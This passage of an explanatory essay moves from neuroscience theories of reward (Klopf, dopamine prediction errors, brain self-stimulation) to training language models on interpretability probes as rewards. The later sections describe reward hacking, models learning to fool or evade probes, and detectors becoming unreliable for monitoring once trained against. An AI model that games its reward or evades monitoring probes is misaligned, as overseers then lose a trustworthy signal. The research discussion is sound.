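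Klopf explained this with the same learning rule. The damaged patch sends constant excitation to the other side, so neurons there receive excitation whenever they fire. Their excitatory synapses strengthen until the neurons no longer need the extra input. They then send abnormal excitation or inhibition to further regions, and the disease spreads until the signals become too weak or the affected regions form a closed loop. Klopf noted in support that an independent mirror focus did not form when surgeons cut the patch off from its other inputs. Zerosetting predicts this because a single group of inputs cannot reinforce itself.

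The two-neuron example and Klopf's account both describe runaway excitation. It is the normal result under the example's simplified rule, but Klopf considered it a disease that starts with an injury and that healthy brains avoid. *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983) quotes the preface of Klopf's later book, which says that neurons pursue excitation "within well-defined limits that preclude an epileptic outcome" except in pathological cases. In the same preface, Klopf wrote that the theory was far from proven and would need difficult experiments on neurons.

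The theory's ability to explain epilepsy counts in its favour, but epilepsy also exposes a weakness in using excitation as the goal. Neurons in a seizure receive a great deal of excitation, so many of them are doing very well by the theory's measure. That measure gives no reason to prefer a healthy brain. The reason has to come from the limits, which Klopf justified by their value for learning and survival.

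### Paying artificial neurons to fire

Ott (2020), in *Giving Up Control Neurons as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a modern network of self-interested units. Each unit has its own policy, a small neural network that chooses at every step whether to fire or stay silent. Klopf's neurons get their reward from the excitation that follows firing, but Ott's units receive a positive reward for firing and a negative one for silence. The shortcut is even simpler here, because a unit can maximize its reward by always firing. If the rewards are +1 and −1, it earns 100 in 100 steps whatever its inputs are, and its constant output gives the rest of the network no information about them.

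Ott therefore added other rewards. A sparsity reward penalizes units that fire when too many others are active. A prediction reward goes to units whose firing predicts the activity of the units they connect to. The same small group could still satisfy both by firing at every step, because total activity would stay at the right level and the units would predict one another perfectly. To prevent this, Ott penalized units that are always active or always silent. All units also received a reward for the performance of the whole network.

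The test was CartPole, a simulated version of the pole-balancing task. The table gives the average number of episodes, over ten runs, that a network needed to reach a set level of performance. Training stopped after 20,000 episodes.

| Rewards | One layer | Two layers | Five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 7,691 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Task reward and all local rewards | 1,480 | 1,910 | 4,824 |

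With only the task reward, networks of two or five layers never reached the target. The local rewards clearly helped, perhaps because they gave each unit feedback on its own behaviour, whereas the task reward was the same for every unit. But Ott did not train a network on the firing reward alone or remove the local rewards one at a time, so the experiment does not show whether units rewarded only for firing would get stuck, or which of the other rewards prevented it. Ott describes the results as very preliminary.

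### Theories with the opposite sign

Other theories start from the fact that firing and synaptic transmission use a lot of energy, so a neuron might learn to reduce them. *Neurons Learn by Predicting Future Activity* (Luczak, McNaughton and Kubo, 2022) derives a learning rule from the assumption that a neuron keeps its energy use low. On that assumption alone, a neuron would do best never to fire, the opposite of runaway excitation. The derivation avoids this result by including a benefit of activity: when a neuron activates its neighbours, more blood flows to the area and brings more energy.

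Under the resulting rule, a neuron adjusts its synapses according to the difference between its actual activity and the activity it predicted. Artificial networks learned with this rule, and recordings from awake animals showed that a neuron's later activity is partly predictable from what came just before. These findings show that the rule is feasible, but neurons could learn by prediction for reasons unrelated to saving energy.

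*Learning in Networks of Cortical Neurons* (Shahaf and Marom, 2001) gives more direct evidence that networks can learn responses that reduce their input. Shahaf and Marom grew rat neurons in a dish and stimulated them about every one to three seconds. When a chosen response appeared shortly after a pulse, they stopped the stimulation for five minutes. Over repeated cycles, the networks produced the response after fewer and fewer pulses. If stimulation were simply a reward, removing it should have discouraged the response.

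*Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2017) reproduced this behaviour in simulated networks and traced it to the timing of firing. In the paper's model, a synapse gets stronger if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if the input arrives just after. Suppose an electrode makes neuron A fire, A makes neuron B fire, and B's firing switches off the electrode. The synapse from A to B gets stronger because A fired first. If the electrode had stayed on, A would soon have fired again, just after B, and weakened the synapse.

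The network therefore learns to stop the stimulation, although no neuron registers it as a punishment or calculates how much energy it uses. As in Klopf's theory, how useful this learning is depends on the wiring around the network. Shahaf and Marom's networks learned the chosen response because the experimenters switched off the current when that response appeared.

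## What brains show about activation and reward

Passing a current into many parts of an animal's brain rewards the animal, which is the best evidence for Klopf's proposal that excitation is reward. But the effect depends on where the current goes, and recordings from single neurons show that activity often doesn't correspond to reward.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats send current into their own brains by pressing a lever. Olds describes the chance observation that led to this idea in *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*. A rat that received a half-second pulse whenever it entered one corner of an enclosure kept returning to that corner.

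According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, pressing the lever delivered current during the first three hours and did nothing during the next 30 minutes. Olds and Milner measured the share of 30-second periods in which the rat pressed at least once. They considered the stimulated site rewarding if the rat pressed more with the current on, and punishing if it pressed less.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) gives the rates from later experiments. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour, mostly by accident, and five times or fewer in each later hour. With rewarding current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 when the electrode was in one part of the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

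Rapid pressing in a small box could have been a compulsion, so Olds also put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had received no current since the day before, so an after-effect of the last pulse could not explain their speed. Rats also crossed a floor that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and put up with far more pain than hungry rats did for food. In another experiment, rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat almost stopped eating when they could stimulate themselves instead, and would have starved if the experimenters had not stepped in.

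These results were a serious problem for the leading theory of the time, that reward is a fall in stimulation, such as when hunger eases. Olds concluded that the brain cannot work mainly to reduce its own excitation, because so much of the brain drives behaviour that increases excitation.

The same experiments also count against the identity claim. In one early study, researchers implanted 76 electrodes in a roughly random sample of midbrain and forebrain sites. Rats sought stimulation at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, and stimulation at the other 29 had no effect on motivation. Stimulation was therefore not rewarding at more than half of the sites, although it presumably excited neurons there too. Olds later put the rewarding share at a quarter to a third of the points tested and the aversive share at about one in 12.

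A stronger current did not always produce more reward either. It excites neurons farther from the tip of the electrode. At one forebrain site, rats pressed the lever at the same rate whether the current was 10 or 150 microamperes, which suggests that only a small group of cells produced the reward and the surrounding ones were neutral. In the middle of the hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating and other drives, pressing sometimes slowed as the current rose. Olds thought the current had spread to neighbouring cells whose activation was punishing.

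A defender of the identity claim could reply that electrodes are imprecise. Exciting one group of cells may inhibit many others, so rats might avoid exactly those sites where stimulation lowers the brain's total excitation. Answering this objection requires evidence about particular cells. Dopamine neurons are the obvious candidates because, as *The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli* points out, most self-stimulation sites lie along their projections.

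### Dopamine and the difference from expectation

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and send long fibres to the striatum, a region involved in learning and action. The lower part of the striatum includes the nucleus accumbens. In the early 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons while monkeys learned that a cue, such as a light, predicted a reward. At first, many neurons fired when the reward arrived. After learning, few responded to the reward and more responded to the cue. Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague (1995), in *Predictive Hebbian Learning*, proposed that the neurons signal the reward prediction error from temporal-difference learning.

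The formula gives the same pattern. Suppose that one drop of juice is worth 1, that it follows the light after a short delay, and that the monkey cannot tell when the light will come on. Ignoring discounting, the errors (reward received + newly expected − previously expected) are:

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the time of the juice |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, juice arrives | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
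| After learning, juice arrives | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no juice | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

The recordings match all three rows. An unexpected reward produces a burst of firing, an expected one produces no change, and an expected one that doesn't arrive produces a dip below the usual rate. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that 55% to 80% of the neurons recorded in the 1997 paper that established this idea behaved this way.

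The firing therefore corresponds to a difference from expectation, not to an amount of reward. The same drop of juice can come with a burst of firing or with no change, depending on whether the monkey expected it. If two drops arrive when the monkey expects one, the error is 2 + 0 − 1 = +1, the same as for a single unexpected drop.

The identity claim still fails if we add up the errors over each trial. The totals are 1, 1 and 0, which match the juice, but only because nothing predicted the light. If the monkey could predict when the light would come on, the error at the light would disappear too, and a trial with juice would add up to 0.

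Later experiments tested the formula more closely. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter, describes evidence that expecting a reward subtracts from the neurons' response, as the formula requires, rather than dividing it. The chapter also describes a test by Waelti and colleagues based on blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new cue if a familiar one already predicts the reward. When they presented a new cue together with one that already predicted reward, dopamine neurons showed no substantial response to the reward, and the animals later responded only weakly to the new cue. When the familiar cue had never predicted reward, the neurons responded strongly to the reward and the animals learned more about the new cue.

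### Adding an error by hand

Recordings alone cannot show that dopamine causes learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) used optogenetics, which controls genetically modified neurons with light. They taught rats that one cue predicted a reward, then added a second cue and gave the same reward. Normally the first cue would have blocked learning about the second, because the rats already expected the reward and the prediction error was 1 − 1 = 0. But when the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons as the expected reward arrived, the rats learned about the second cue.

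Stimulating dopamine neurons could also offset the usual drop in responding when the reward stopped or water replaced sugar solution. In other experiments, briefly inhibiting these neurons acted like a negative prediction error. Dudman reports in *Dissociable contributions of phasic dopamine activity to reward and prediction* that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward can be enough to start and maintain reward-seeking, even at intensities matched to natural activity.

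These experiments support the carrier claim, because changing the activation changed what the animals learned. They also indicate why a burst of dopamine reinforces behaviour. Dopamine fibres reach synapses between the cortex and the striatum, which change when the sending and receiving neurons are both active and dopamine arrives. This dopamine input resembles the separate reward line that Barto and Sutton gave their artificial neurons.

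### Recent challenges to the prediction-error account

Some recent findings suggest that dopamine signals errors about more than reward. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice, and that the response faded to baseline as the cues became familiar. No reward was received or expected, so the standard reward prediction error would be zero. A defender of the standard theory could treat novelty as a small reward, much like the exploration bonuses in machine learning, but that would add an assumption to the theory.

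Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented the cue after the reward instead of before it. The animals formed two opposing associations between the cue and that particular reward. Inhibiting dopamine neurons during the change from reward to cue abolished both. Control tests showed no sign that this inhibition made the cue unpleasant, although it should have if dopamine carried only value. Seitz and colleagues conclude that dopamine errors act as a general teaching signal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) likewise finds that dopamine is critical for learning about events that involve no reward.

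In the standard account of learning, an animal sees a cue, predicts what will follow and corrects the prediction. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose, more radically, that animals instead look back from a meaningful event, such as a reward, to find its likely cause, and that dopamine starts this search. Their dopamine measurements fitted this model and not the standard one.

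Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a further consequence in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. They gave two groups of 19 thirsty mice a short tone followed by sugar water, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other.

| | 60 seconds apart | 600 seconds apart |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before dopamine responded to the tone | 36 | 3.6 |
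| Trials before the mice licked in anticipation | 94 | 8.8 |

Both groups needed about an hour and a half of training before they licked in response to the tone, so removing nine out of ten trials made no difference to the total time. Standard models update their predictions after every trial and don't link the size of the update to the time between rewards. A modeller could make the learning rate proportional to that time, but the theory behind these models gives no reason to do so, whereas the backward-looking model predicts the relationship.

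The dispute is still open. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weakened an animal's response to a cue more when they were unannounced than when another cue signaled them, and the team took this as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that animals may treat different cues for the same reward as equivalent, which would protect what they had learned. On the other side, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes mice choosing between two options whose payoffs could switch without warning. Prediction errors matched measured dopamine best when the model calculated them from the mouse's likely beliefs about which option was currently better. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the temporal-difference framework substantially or to abandon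 it.

None of these alternatives supports the identity claim. Whether dopamine signals errors in predicting reward or other events, or the need to look for a cause, it matters because of what it makes the rest of the brain learn.

### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that brains produce the pull towards a reward separately from the pleasure of getting it. They call the first "wanting" and the second "liking", neither of which has to be conscious.

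Researchers measure wanting by how much an animal eats, how hard it works, or how strongly a cue spurs it to seek a reward. To measure liking, they put a solution directly into the animal's mouth, so that it tastes the solution without having to seek it, and record its face. Like human babies, rats stick out their tongues rhythmically at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge, Robinson and their collaborators found several cases in which the two measures separate:

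| Condition | Wanting | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with nearly all the dopamine in the striatum destroyed | They stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding | Normal reactions to sweet tastes |
| Mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine outside their cells | They ran to sweet food faster | No increase |
| Rats with current in the lateral hypothalamus | They ate more | No increase, and sometimes more gaping |

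Liking can also change without a change in wanting. When the researchers made dopamine-depleted rats ill after a sweet taste, the rats later gaped at the taste, a sign of disgust, although they still had no interest in eating anything.

The third row of the table matters most for the self-stimulation experiments. Olds had found that the same electrode could make a rat eat more and press for current more than 1,000 times an hour. If such stimulation does not make food more pleasant, the rat's pressing is weak evidence that the current feels good. "Pleasure centre" may therefore have been the wrong name. Olds did report that human patients with electrodes repeatedly gave positive accounts, but he described those accounts as often confused.

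Other work also connects dopamine with seeking. Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) found that dopamine projections in rats mediate the effect of cues on reward-seeking but not the retrieval of the reward (*Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval*). Yawata, Shikano and colleagues (2023) found that dopamine release can come before even an unpleasant stimulus if a mouse is seeking it (*Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice*).

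The main objection to this work is that facial reactions may be reflexes. Rats whose forebrain no longer connects to the brainstem still make them, and those rats presumably don't feel pleasure in the ordinary way. Berridge replies that in intact animals the reactions change with hunger and learning, as pleasure should. Even if the reactions are an imperfect measure of pleasure, some response to the value of a taste survives the loss of dopamine, so dopamine activity cannot be everything people mean by reward.

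### Reward with less firing

In some parts of the brain, reward comes with less activity. *Acute Effects of Nicotine Amplify Accumbal Neural Responses during Nicotine-Taking Behavior* includes recordings from 64 neurons in the nucleus accumbens of rats that pressed a lever for sugar. Around the press that earned the sugar, 13 neurons fired more and 15 fired less. Whether firing rises or falls depends partly on the type of cell. *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* reports that when animals began to eat, activity rose in accumbens cells with D1 dopamine receptors and fell in those with D2 receptors.

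Experiments that change the activity support the same conclusion. Damaging the shell, the outer part of the accumbens, makes animals eat more, and stimulating it makes them eat less, according to *Direct hypothalamic and indirect trans-pallidal, trans-thalamic, or trans-septal control of accumbens signaling*. Silencing area 25, a region of the frontal cortex, made marmosets drink more sugar solution, and overactivating it made them drink less. Neither change affected how much water they drank, according to *Subcallosal area 25*, so thirst alone does not explain the difference.

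*Intra-Accumbens Baclofen, But Not Muscimol, Increases Second Order Instrumental Responding* gives a likely explanation for why an animal keeps eating when neurons in the accumbens are silenced. The accumbens's output neurons inhibit their targets, so the targets fire more when those neurons go quiet. Suppose a cell in a feeding region would fire 30 times a second on its own, and input from the accumbens lowers this to 10. If the accumbens neurons stop firing, the cell's rate returns to 30 and the animal keeps eating.

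The identity claim could still hold in some form, because excitation does rise further along the pathway. But the accumbens neurons themselves become less active just as the animal gets the food it has worked for, so if every neuron's own excitation were its reward, each of these meals would punish them.

Other neurons become more active when things go badly. In 2007, Masayuki Matsumoto and Okihide Hikosaka recorded from the lateral habenula, a small structure near the centre of the brain, while monkeys performed a task for juice. Its neurons fired more when a signal meant that no juice was coming and when expected juice failed to arrive. They fired less when a signal meant that juice was coming. Stimulating the habenula inhibited dopamine neurons, so the same disappointment raises activity in the habenula and lowers it in dopamine neurons.

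Activity in a single type of cell can look rewarding by one measure and unrewarding by another. In *Nucleus accumbens D2-expressing neurons*, Requejo-Mendoza, Arias-Montaño and Gutierrez (2025) used light to activate D2 cells. At 20 pulses per second, this reduced the animals' preference for sugar and disrupted their licking. But activating D2 cells also increased self-stimulation, meaning the animals worked to have the cells activated.

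### Could the right circuit be reward?

Neural activity can carry a reward signal or cause reinforcement, but whether it does depends on which cells are active, when they fire and what they connect to. The evidence therefore rules out the general claim that activation is reward.

A defender could retreat to a narrower theory in which reward is a burst of firing in certain dopamine neurons. Researchers found these neurons by watching what animals learn and work for, but that doesn't count against the theory. Chemists also had to start with the liquid in rivers and lakes before they could discover that water is H₂O.

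The comparison with water fails because H₂O is water wherever it is, whereas the effects of a dopamine burst depend on where the neurons connect. If a surgeon could redirect the fibres of dopamine neurons to a leg muscle, the same burst would no longer strengthen the synapses that had just been active in the striatum. The narrower theory would therefore have to include the connections and their effects, and would then reduce to the claim that activity is reward when it does what reward does. Its proponents would also have to choose whether reward means learning, wanting or liking, because no single signal seems to produce all three.

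The two claims also give different accounts of the rats that gave up food for current. If firing in the right circuit is reward, the rats were getting a great deal of it and nothing had gone wrong. If the firing carries a signal that normally depends on food and other useful things, the electrode was producing a false signal. The second account explains why the signal usually helps a rat survive and why it nearly killed the rats in this experiment.

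## Reading a reward from a network's features

A neuroscientist has to discover which neurons carry a reward signal, but a developer can choose almost any activity in a language model and use it as one. This makes sense only if the activity is good evidence of something the developer wants, such as a true statement. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has found many candidates called features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to concepts. A feature that is reliable evidence in ordinary text can become unreliable when a model is trained to increase it.

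### How a probe turns activations into a score

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A probe combines these numbers into a score. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

Suppose a layer has only three units, with activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 while the model reads a claim. If the probe's weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 1.0, and the probe subtracts a constant of 1.5, the sum is 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.0. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻¹) turns this into 0.73, or a 73% chance that the claim is false. A developer could then reward the model for writing claims with low scores.

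Developers usually set the weights by collecting claims that a person or another model has labelled true or false, then running an algorithm that adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. Confidence rewards need no such labels, because their formulas are fixed in advance.

### Training a model to correct its claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims, or hallucinations. The researchers, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, asked the model roughly 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history.

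A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied the labels by extracting about 5 million checkable claims from Gemma's answers and looking them up on the web. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported and left 12% undecided. Gemma then kept, retracted or corrected each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the retractions and corrections. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

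Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to these labels:

| Probe | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Localization | Which words belong to the same claim |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false |
| Correction | Whether a correction fixes the error |
| Retraction | Whether a retraction withdraws the right thing |

Each round of training has four steps. First, the model answers a question, and a frozen copy of the original model reads the answer. The first two probes use the copy's activations to find claims with at least a 70% chance of being false. Second, the model writes 32 responses to each doubtful claim, choosing each time whether to keep, retract or correct it. Third, the frozen copy reads the responses, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. Finally, the algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same claim and makes the better responses more likely.

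The reward also depends on the quality of the text. The frozen copy answers questions about each response in words, such as whether it is readable and whether it identifies the error. Suppose the model has given the wrong opening year for a bridge. Its responses might earn the following rewards:

| Response | Probe score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific new year | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives a less precise correction | 0.80 | 0.65 |
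| Withdraws the year | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Says vaguely that something may be wrong | Not used | 0 |
| Is unreadable | Not used | −0.20 |

Retractions earn less because the researchers preferred corrections. They subtracted a penalty from the score for a retraction, then multiplied the result by 0.65. The penalty grew whenever more than 40% of the responses were retractions. In this example the penalty is 0.1, so the reward is (0.90 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52.

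### What the 58% consists of

Prasad and colleagues report that their full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For this result, the trained model wrote 32 responses to each doubtful claim. The system took the most common choice between keeping, retracting and correcting, then used the response of that kind with the highest probe score. The reduction has three parts:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction in percentage points |
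|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 10 |
| Corrections and retractions left in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| Claims they repaired no longer counted | 7.4 | 13 |

Only the first 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. The largest part came from inserting each correction or retraction into the answer and letting the model continue. The text that followed contained fewer false claims, perhaps because the model's own admission of a mistake made it more cautious. The answers also contained 7% fewer checkable claims, a drop too small to explain much of the effect.

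Without any reinforcement learning, the original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when the probes picked out its doubtful claims and its responses, one per claim, stayed in the text. The trained model's reduction with one response per claim works out to about 57%, so training on the probe rewards added roughly 26 percentage points. That gain is substantial but less than half of the headline figure.

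Training also made the model worse at defending true claims. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were true. Before training, the model kept between 29% and 44% of these, depending on the run. Afterwards it kept almost none, because the reward rules offer nothing for correctly keeping a claim. The 58% figure already accounts for the true claims that the model wrongly changed, which number about 0.9 per answer.

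In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the text. One question concerned *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real court case. The model first corrected a false detail about the case, then wrongly stated that it had never heard of the case. From then on, it alternated between describing the case and retracting the description.

The model first learned the easier way to earn reward, which was to withdraw false claims rather than correct them. After 60 steps, it correctly withdrew about half of the false claims that the probes caught but corrected only 3%. A growing penalty on retractions then shifted it towards corrections. After 360 steps, it corrected about 17% and withdrew 36%, so its overall success rate was about the same as at step 60. The probes measured each kind of response separately, and the researchers had to decide how much to reward each.

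Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, using the same instructions. If it consistently labels some kind of true claim as false, the probes can learn that error and the evaluation will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely but might not reveal a bias confined to one subject.

### The cost of the rewards

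Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the probe rewards for the first 300 training steps cost $3,818. Having Gemini check every response with a web search would have cost at least $344,064. The second figure is 300 steps × 32,768 responses per step × $0.035 per search, and it excludes extra responses that the algorithm would have discarded.

The smaller figure excludes the cost of the labels needed to fit the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice in batches of ten, which takes about a million requests, and graded about 660,000 responses. If each request used one search at the same price, the labels cost about $58,000. Including them raises the cost of the probe rewards to about $62,000 and reduces the saving from ninetyfold to between fivefold and sixfold. Developers pay for the labels only once, so the saving grows if they can reuse the probes in longer or repeated training.

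### Stored judgment

The probes learned what counts as a false claim or a good correction from Gemini, which had access to the web. Their weights store Gemini's judgments in a form that takes little compute to apply to new text. The reward is therefore closer to an external reward than to one the model makes for itself, although no external judge takes part in each training step. Prasad and colleagues call the probe's output a measure of the model's "belief", which can give the impression that the model is learning from its own sense of what is true.

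A probe can only use information already in the activations, so the model's features still contribute something. To compare this information with what the model can put into words, Prasad and colleagues had the original Gemma write 256 responses to each doubtful claim, then chose among them using either the probes or Gemma's own written grades from 1 to 10. The responses chosen with the probes dealt successfully with 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for those chosen with the written grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written grades made the model hallucinate more.

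The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations rank the responses better than its written grades do. But the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded responses, while Gemma wrote its grades without that training. Some of the gap could disappear if Gemma were trained to grade on the same examples. A fairer comparison for the experiment as a whole is fine-tuning Gemma directly on the data used to fit the two reward probes. This reduced hallucinations by 39%, compared with 31% for the original model with the probes and 57% after reinforcement learning. Only one run tested the fine-tuned model, but the result suggests that the probes made better use of the labels than direct imitation did.

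### Other rewards built from features

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (Chai, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. It uses a few examples of people's preferences to adjust a model's activations, without retraining the model, and then derives a score from the probabilities the model gives to output tokens. The adjusted activations change how the model evaluates answers, whereas a probe computes a score directly from activations. The paper also introduces PreferenceHack, a test in which a reward model has to choose between two answers without being misled by features that invite reward hacking. The method did better than GPT-4o on this test, but ranking prepared pairs is easier than withstanding a learner that keeps writing new answers in search of a higher score.

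Another approach makes the reward easier to inspect. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model on such a list. Its formula is

r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_M z_M,

where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its weight. For a model with 4,096 activations per token, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active. The weights come from training on 80,000 pairs of answers with known preferences.

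If three features are active at 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, with weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4, the reward is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. A developer who thinks the first feature counts for too much can lower its weight to 0.1, which reduces the reward to 0.2. Answers that do not activate the feature keep the same reward. Zhang and colleagues used this method to adjust how their model rewarded safety-related text.

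A feature can be easy to interpret and still be a poor thing to reward. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and was active on a passage that ended with a boxed numerical answer. A learner might raise this part of the reward just by adding calculations, even wrong ones. The feature's label would at least help a developer notice the problem.

A breakdown of the reward can also mislead. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, split the scores of two reward models into contributions from each part of the network, then replaced each part's activity with its activity on another answer and measured how much the reward changed. The average correlations between the ranking by contribution and the ranking by effect were −0.26 and −0.03, far from the value near 1 expected if large contributions meant large effects. One possible reason is that other parts can compensate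 for a change. Zhang and colleagues' final formula avoids this problem because changing a weight has exactly the effect the formula predicts, but it does not explain what made the feature active.

Features can also correct a reward from another source. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract a feature's score from the reward so that a model does not learn an unwanted trait:

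r′ = r − λ·s.

The corrected reward is r − λs, where r is the original reward, s measures the trait and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a flattering answer gets a reward of 2.0 and a plain one 1.5, with flattery scores of 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the rewards become 1.2 and 1.4, so the plain answer now gets the higher reward. To test this correction, Bhalla and colleagues altered 5% of the training data to teach a model traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. The correction substantially reduced the traits, though by different amounts. The feature has a smaller role here than in the Goodfire experiment, because the original reward still determines what counts as a good answer. If λ is too large, however, the model can increase its reward by becoming needlessly blunt.

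### When a high activation stops being evidence

A probe's accuracy depends on the text it scores. Suppose a developer tests a probe on 1,000 corrections, of which 150 are right. It gives high scores to 90 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so a correction with a high score is right 90% of the time. The 10 wrong corrections share an unusual style. If training makes that style 100 times as common and changes nothing else, 1,000 wrong corrections will get high scores, along with the same 90 right ones. A correction with a high score will then be right only about 8% of the time.

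Researchers can use a technique called activation maximization to build an image that activates a chosen unit in an image network as strongly as possible. They start with random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, change all the pixels to raise the activation, and repeat. The final image may activate the unit more strongly than any photograph, yet look like meaningless texture.

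A simple version of the can robot's vision unit shows how this is possible. Suppose the unit takes the brightness of 10,000 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies half of the values by 0.01 and the other half by −0.01, and adds up the results. A photograph of a can gives an activation of 5, and an evenly grey wall gives 0. Brightening the wall's positively weighted pixels by 0.1 and darkening the others by 0.1 adds only 0.001 per pixel. Over all the pixels this adds 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so the speckled wall activates the unit twice as strongly as the can does.

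High activation may still be excellent evidence of a can in ordinary photographs, because they almost never contain that pattern of speckles. Maximization finds the pattern because it searches images that no camera would produce.

A language model trained on a probe reward receives only a score for each complete response, so it cannot adjust its text the way an image can be adjusted pixel by pixel. But the Goodfire experiment used nearly 12 million scored responses, and the algorithm made whatever scored well more common. With enough attempts, this process can also move the text away from the kind of examples on which the probe was reliable.

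### A frozen copy and checks on the text

Researchers who want recognisable pictures from activation maximization add restrictions that keep the search closer to natural images, such as requiring neighbouring pixels to have similar colours. The text-quality scores in the Goodfire experiment have a similar purpose. A response that is unreadable, vague or off topic receives little or no reward, however high its probe score. The usual penalty for drifting also applies.

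The frozen copy protects against a different failure. If the probe read the activations of the model in training, the model could increase its reward by changing how it represents the same text. Because the probe reads the frozen copy instead, the model can increase its reward only by writing different text.

These defences seem to have worked. By Gemini's grading, the share of false claims caught by the probes that the model dealt with successfully rose from 17% at the start of training to 52% after 360 steps. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's own activations as on the frozen copy's. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) acknowledges that simpler ways of training on a probe do teach models to evade it, but reports that this design kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

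Freezing the scorer is not enough by itself, since Zhao and colleagues' model learned to exploit a frozen copy that measured self-certainty. Goodfire's probes had the advantage of learning from external labels, including many examples of failed corrections. The responses in Goodfire's work were also short, averaging about 180 tokens, and had to pass the text checks. It is not clear which of these differences mattered most.

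Prasad and colleagues think it was easier for the model to learn good corrections than to fool the probe, but they accept that further optimization could change this. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) also leaves open how much harder it is to fool a probe when the learner receives only the probe's score. Training on a detector can also make it unreliable for monitoring, so developers may need to keep some detectors out of training.

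### Rewarding thoughts as well as behaviour

A drawback of the frozen copy is that its reward, though computed inside a network, depends only on the learner's behaviour. The copy processes only the text, so two models that write the same words get the same reward, whatever their own activations were. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, argues that rewards should sometimes depend on what the learner is thinking.

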